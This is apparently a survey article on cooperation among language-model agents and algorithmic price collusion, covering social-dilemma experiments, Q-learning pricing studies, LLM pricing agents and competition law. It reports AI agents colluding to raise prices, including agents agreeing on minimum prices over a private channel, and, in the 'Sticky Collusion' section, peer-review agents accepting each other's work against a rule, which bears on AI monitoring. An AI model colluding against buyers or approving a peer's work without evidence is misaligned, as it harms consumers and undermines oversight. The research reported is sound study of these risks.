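When the goal was stated, most models stopped wasting units at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. Strong risk aversion could explain why Claude and Gemini contributed so much at 10% risk, but not why models contributed at zero risk or why Qwen and Grok kept contributing after the outcome was settled.

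Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain this behavior either. When the researchers asked separately which strategy would earn more, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly at each level of risk, but they still contributed nearly the same amount at every level.

In these experiments, unlike in CoopEval, selection didn't always favour cooperation. Group members share one pool, so whoever contributes least earns the most. If higher-earning models spread within a single group of six, the lowest contributor takes over. At 90% risk, the resulting groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of randomly chosen models. In a population of 30 that formed new groups at random, selection instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, where contributing an equal share, as it does, is also best for the group.

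Models can also resemble people on average without making decisions the way people do. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, had nine open-weight models replay a human experiment in which hundreds of players interacted with their neighbours in a network. A version of Llama 4 came closest to the human cooperation rate. But the model players differed from one another much less than the human players did, and they responded differently from people to their neighbours' earlier choices.

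### Wording and familiar games

Small changes in a prompt can matter more than changes in the game. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, Claude 3.5 cooperated 100% of the time when the prompt gave a zero chance of another round, but only 37.5% of the time when it described the same game as lasting exactly one round. The researchers suggest that merely mentioning a possible future encourages models to cooperate.

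Language can have a similar effect. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in English and Vietnamese. The choice of language sometimes affected play as much as the choice of model. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number also changed how much the models cooperated, although it leaves the incentives unchanged.

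Instructions about what attitude to take have even larger effects. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the strategies Claude 4.6 produced when told to be cooperative cooperated with each other 99% of the time, while those it produced when told to be aggressive never cooperated with each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies still cooperated with each other 41% of the time. An agent's owner may therefore influence its play as much as its developer does.

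Earlier models were also sensitive to framing. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models tended to cooperate more when the same game was introduced with a story about sharing between friends. Early models played differently from one another, too. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 rarely defected first, but a study summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4 permanently stopped cooperating after a single defection.

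The prisoner's dilemma is so famous that a model might repeat what it has read instead of working out what to do. Tewolde and colleagues left out the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels, but a model could still recognise the payoffs. The models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers suspect this may be because the game is simple or appears often in training data.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorised answers were little use in their tournaments because the chance of a game ending varied and some opponents were other language models. This makes it unlikely that models copied whole sequences of moves. But the literature contains general advice, such as cooperating when a game is likely to continue, which a model could follow without calculating anything.

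## Collusion among pricing algorithms and AI agents

Collusion is cooperation between sellers that makes buyers worse off. Many experiments on collusion use the same simulated market, in which buyers choose between similar products or buy nothing, and each firm's sales fall gradually as its price rises. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) studies a version with four firms that each pay 1 to supply a unit. In the one-shot equilibrium, every firm charges 1.33. A cartel would charge 2.05, which would raise the firms' total profit by 0.48 per period but cost buyers 0.66.

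The firms face much the same dilemma as players in the donation game. If all four charge the cartel price, each earns 0.20. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 and leaves the others with 0.08 each, the same as every firm earns when all four compete.

### How many firms can collude

In Ray's example of n firms that sell identical products at the same cost, a cartel holds if δ is at least 1 - 1/n. This threshold is 1/2 for two firms, 3/4 for four and 0.99 for a hundred. It rises because each additional firm reduces each firm's share of the cartel's profit, while the profit from undercutting stays the same.

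If rivals take T periods to notice that a firm has undercut them, the condition becomes δᵀ ≥ 1 - 1/n. If δ is 0.99 per day, up to 100 firms can collude when they notice undercutting after one day, but at most three can when it takes them 30 days. Software that constantly checks rivals' prices can therefore make collusion easier even if it does nothing else.

When products differ, a firm that undercuts its rivals doesn't win every customer, so the thresholds are lower. In the simulated market, grim trigger can sustain the cartel price if δ is at least about 0.40 with two firms and 0.56 with four.

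### Testing for threats

In the folk theorems, firms keep prices high because a price cut would lead to punishment. But prices can also be high because firms haven't learned that undercutting would be profitable. Waltman and Kaymak (2008) found that learning algorithms restricted output, and so raised prices, even when they had no memory of past actions and couldn't have punished anyone.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used a test that separates the two explanations. They let pricing algorithms learn until their behaviour settled, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. If threats keep prices high, the other algorithm should respond with lower prices, making the cut unprofitable overall. Prices should then recover if the punishment is temporary.

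The algorithms used Q-learning. Each chose among 15 prices and remembered only what both firms had charged in the previous period. For each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices, it kept an estimate of the long-run profit from each price it could charge next. At first it chose prices at random, and over time it increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. Nobody had programmed the algorithms to collude, and they couldn't communicate.

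Two such algorithms ended up earning 85% of the extra profit they would have made by forming a cartel instead of competing. When one was forced to cut its price, both charged less for a while and usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. If the forced cut was small, both algorithms lowered their prices even further, which is hard to explain unless they were punishing the cut.

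Calvano and colleagues never observed grim trigger. The algorithms experimented while learning, so they needed punishments that ended. Under grim trigger, a random price cut would have trapped them in a long price war.

The algorithms also behaved roughly as the theory implies when collusion was not an equilibrium. Without memory, they earned little more than competitive profits, and at δ = 0.35 the profit gain fell to 16%. The gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. In about half of the two-firm sessions, each algorithm played a best response to the other as long as neither deviated. Their strategies were very rarely subgame-perfect, so their threats of punishment were not fully credible, even though they worked.

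### Learning time and identical algorithms

With typical settings, the algorithms needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take years even if each period lasted only a few minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier and that firms could train their algorithms in simulations first. But collusion doesn't transfer easily to a new rival. When they paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, although it recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

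Their main experiments also used identical algorithms, which may coordinate more easily. They acknowledge that the result needs testing with different kinds of algorithms.

Other economists question whether the algorithms really learn to collude. Lee cites studies by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues that found that too little experimentation can produce prices that only look collusive. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices can depend on whether an algorithm also learns from the profits it would have made at other prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues respond that the algorithms in that work experiment mechanically, and that algorithms that experiment at random do genuinely learn to collude.

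### High prices without threats

Prices can also stay high when neither firm makes threats and both try to maximise their profits. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes research on how simple learning algorithms can cause this. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues consider a seller that uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run does about as well as the best fixed price would have. A second seller then looks for prices that are profitable against this algorithm. Prices end up close to the monopoly level, even if the second seller can't react to the first.

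For example, suppose sellers A and B offer the same product and have no costs, and one buyer per period will pay up to 1. B draws a new price at random each period, regardless of what A has done. The price is 1 with probability 37% and otherwise lies between 0.37 and 1, with lower prices more likely. B can choose the probabilities so that A earns about 0.37 per period on average at any price in this range, then adjust them slightly so that A earns the most by pricing just below 1.

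A's algorithm therefore learns to charge almost 1. A sells whenever B charges 1, and B sells in the other periods at an average price of 0.58. Each seller earns about 0.37 per period, and buyers pay 0.74 on average, although competition would drive the price to 0. B has no reason to undercut more often, because A's algorithm would then learn to charge less.

A forced price cut would reveal no punishment here, because B never reacts to A, and one unusual price from B would hardly change what A's algorithm has learned. The test can show that threats exist, but finding no punishment doesn't mean prices are competitive.

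### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in the two-firm version of the simulated market. The agents saw recent prices, their own sales and profits, and notes they had written in the previous period. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

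The agents soon charged more than the competitive price. How much more depended on small differences in the prompt. Pairs of agents earned close to the monopoly profit when their prompt repeated the instruction not to undermine profitability. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the prompt included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. Later tests with GPT-5.2, and with different kinds of pricing agents in the same market, gave similar results.

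Concern about price wars in the agents' notes was part of the reason they set high prices. Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. This raised its price by about 5% of the difference between the monopoly price and cost. Replacing the notes with sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount.

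The evidence is weaker that the agents' actual punishments were strong enough to deter undercutting. When a rival charged 1 less, agents with the more collusive prompt charged about 0.10 less in the next period, and the response then faded. In this market, a firm that makes the most profitable one-period cut from the monopoly price gains about 22% of one period's monopoly profit. A response of the estimated size would take back only about 8%. The agents might respond more strongly to a large, sudden price cut, but the estimates come from ordinary price changes, not forced ones.

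Agents that can communicate may collude explicitly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports pricing games with three to eight agents that had the same costs and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one warned in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

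Without communicating directly, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too and attributes such behaviour to the agents' similarity, since copies of a model tend to make the same choices. But competing firms with the same costs would also charge the same price, and Anthropic doesn't report how high these prices were.

### Markets with different models

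Lee tested what happens when firms use models from different companies, using four inexpensive ones: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash. Four firms set prices for 200 periods without communicating, and Lee ran each combination 20 times. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods for eight of the eleven combinations. In markets with two models, each model set prices for two firms.

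| Models | Profit (0 = competition, 1 = cartel) | Price (1.33 = competition, 2.05 = cartel) | Buyers' surplus (0 = cartel, 1 = competition) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | -0.19 |
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.76 |
| GPT only | -0.15 | 2.62 | -0.11 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | -0.01 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.32 |
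| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.94 |

Low profits don't always mean that firms are competing. In the GPT markets, prices usually drifted above the cartel level, so firms lost sales and buyers were worse off than under a cartel. Some Gemini markets also got stuck at 3.00, the price every Gemini agent chose in the first period.

Markets with different models were not significantly less collusive overall than markets with a single model. Prices tended to be higher when Gemini was one of two models, because it started high and stopped adjusting early. Lee's evidence for the effects of particular pairs is weak, since none remains significant after correction for the number of comparisons. It is much clearer that GPT made prices less stable, since they settled in only 11 of 100 runs with GPT, compared with 102 of 120 without it.

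Threats don't seem to explain the high prices in the Gemini and Claude markets. After the first 30 periods, Gemini agents lowered their price in the period after a rival undercut them only 22% of the time, and Claude agents 18%. These undercuts arose during normal play and could be as small as a cent, so they are a weaker test than a forced price cut. Still, undercutting was often profitable. In markets with both Gemini and DeepSeek, the DeepSeek firms charged six cents less on average than the Gemini firms and earned considerably more.

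### When the incentive disappears

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studies whether collusion between language models ends once it no longer benefits them. In its experiment, two agents reviewed each other's code checks rather than setting prices. The rules allowed them to accept a result only after seeing the complete log. The logs were too long to send, so following the rules meant always rejecting. But the agents earned 10 points for each correct judgement of the other's work, so accepting usually earned them more.

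Cahyono saved 15 histories for each of three models at the point where both agents had accepted each other's work twice. He then continued each history under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents went on to accept.

| Condition | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
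| Unexplained 10-point penalty for breaking the rule | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded. Equilibrium reasoning doesn't predict that collusion would continue after the reward stopped. In equilibrium, players in a repeated game respond to the past only if doing so is worthwhile from then on. These agents no longer gained anything by accepting incomplete evidence, and the instruction to follow the rule still applied. They seem to have learned from their own record that such evidence was good enough.

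Replacing one agent stopped the pair from colluding only when there was no reward. In that case, the newcomer always rejected, although the remaining agent still accepted 56% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. When the reward continued, newcomers learned to accept too. Within five episodes, collusion had returned in half of the GPT-6 Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new.

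Making the rule possible to follow did work. Once the agents could send complete logs, they rejected nearly all the faulty work that Cahyono had planted.

It is unclear whether price collusion would persist in the same way. Cahyono tried two market games, but new agents didn't start out competing in them, so there was no competitive baseline. The result is more directly relevant to AI safety methods that use one system to check another.

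### Evidence from real markets

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. According to Lee's summary, profit margins in local markets with two firms rose after both had adopted it, but not when only one had. We would expect this pattern from collusion, which one firm can't sustain alone. But it is less direct evidence than a test that forces a price cut, and it doesn't show whether threats kept the margins high.

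Other studies point to different ways software can raise prices. Musolff found patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Brown and MacKay found that prices can rise for all sellers even when only some of them adopt faster pricing technology.

### Competition law

Competition law generally prohibits agreements to fix prices, not high prices themselves. This makes it hard to prosecute firms that keep prices high only by watching and responding to each other, and algorithms can do the same without anyone intending it. The agents in Anthropic's experiment that agreed on minimum prices are closer to an ordinary cartel, but a court would still have to decide whether their owners are responsible.

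This gap remains as of late 2026, but American officials have warned companies not to use their software as an excuse. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" and that companies need to understand how their pricing technology works. That may be difficult with language models. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not.

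Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulation of its market, which they can't do with a human manager. Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. A 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that such instructions didn't reduce collusion between language models, but outside enforcement did.

Authorities would also have to decide which firm to hold responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and won more customers.
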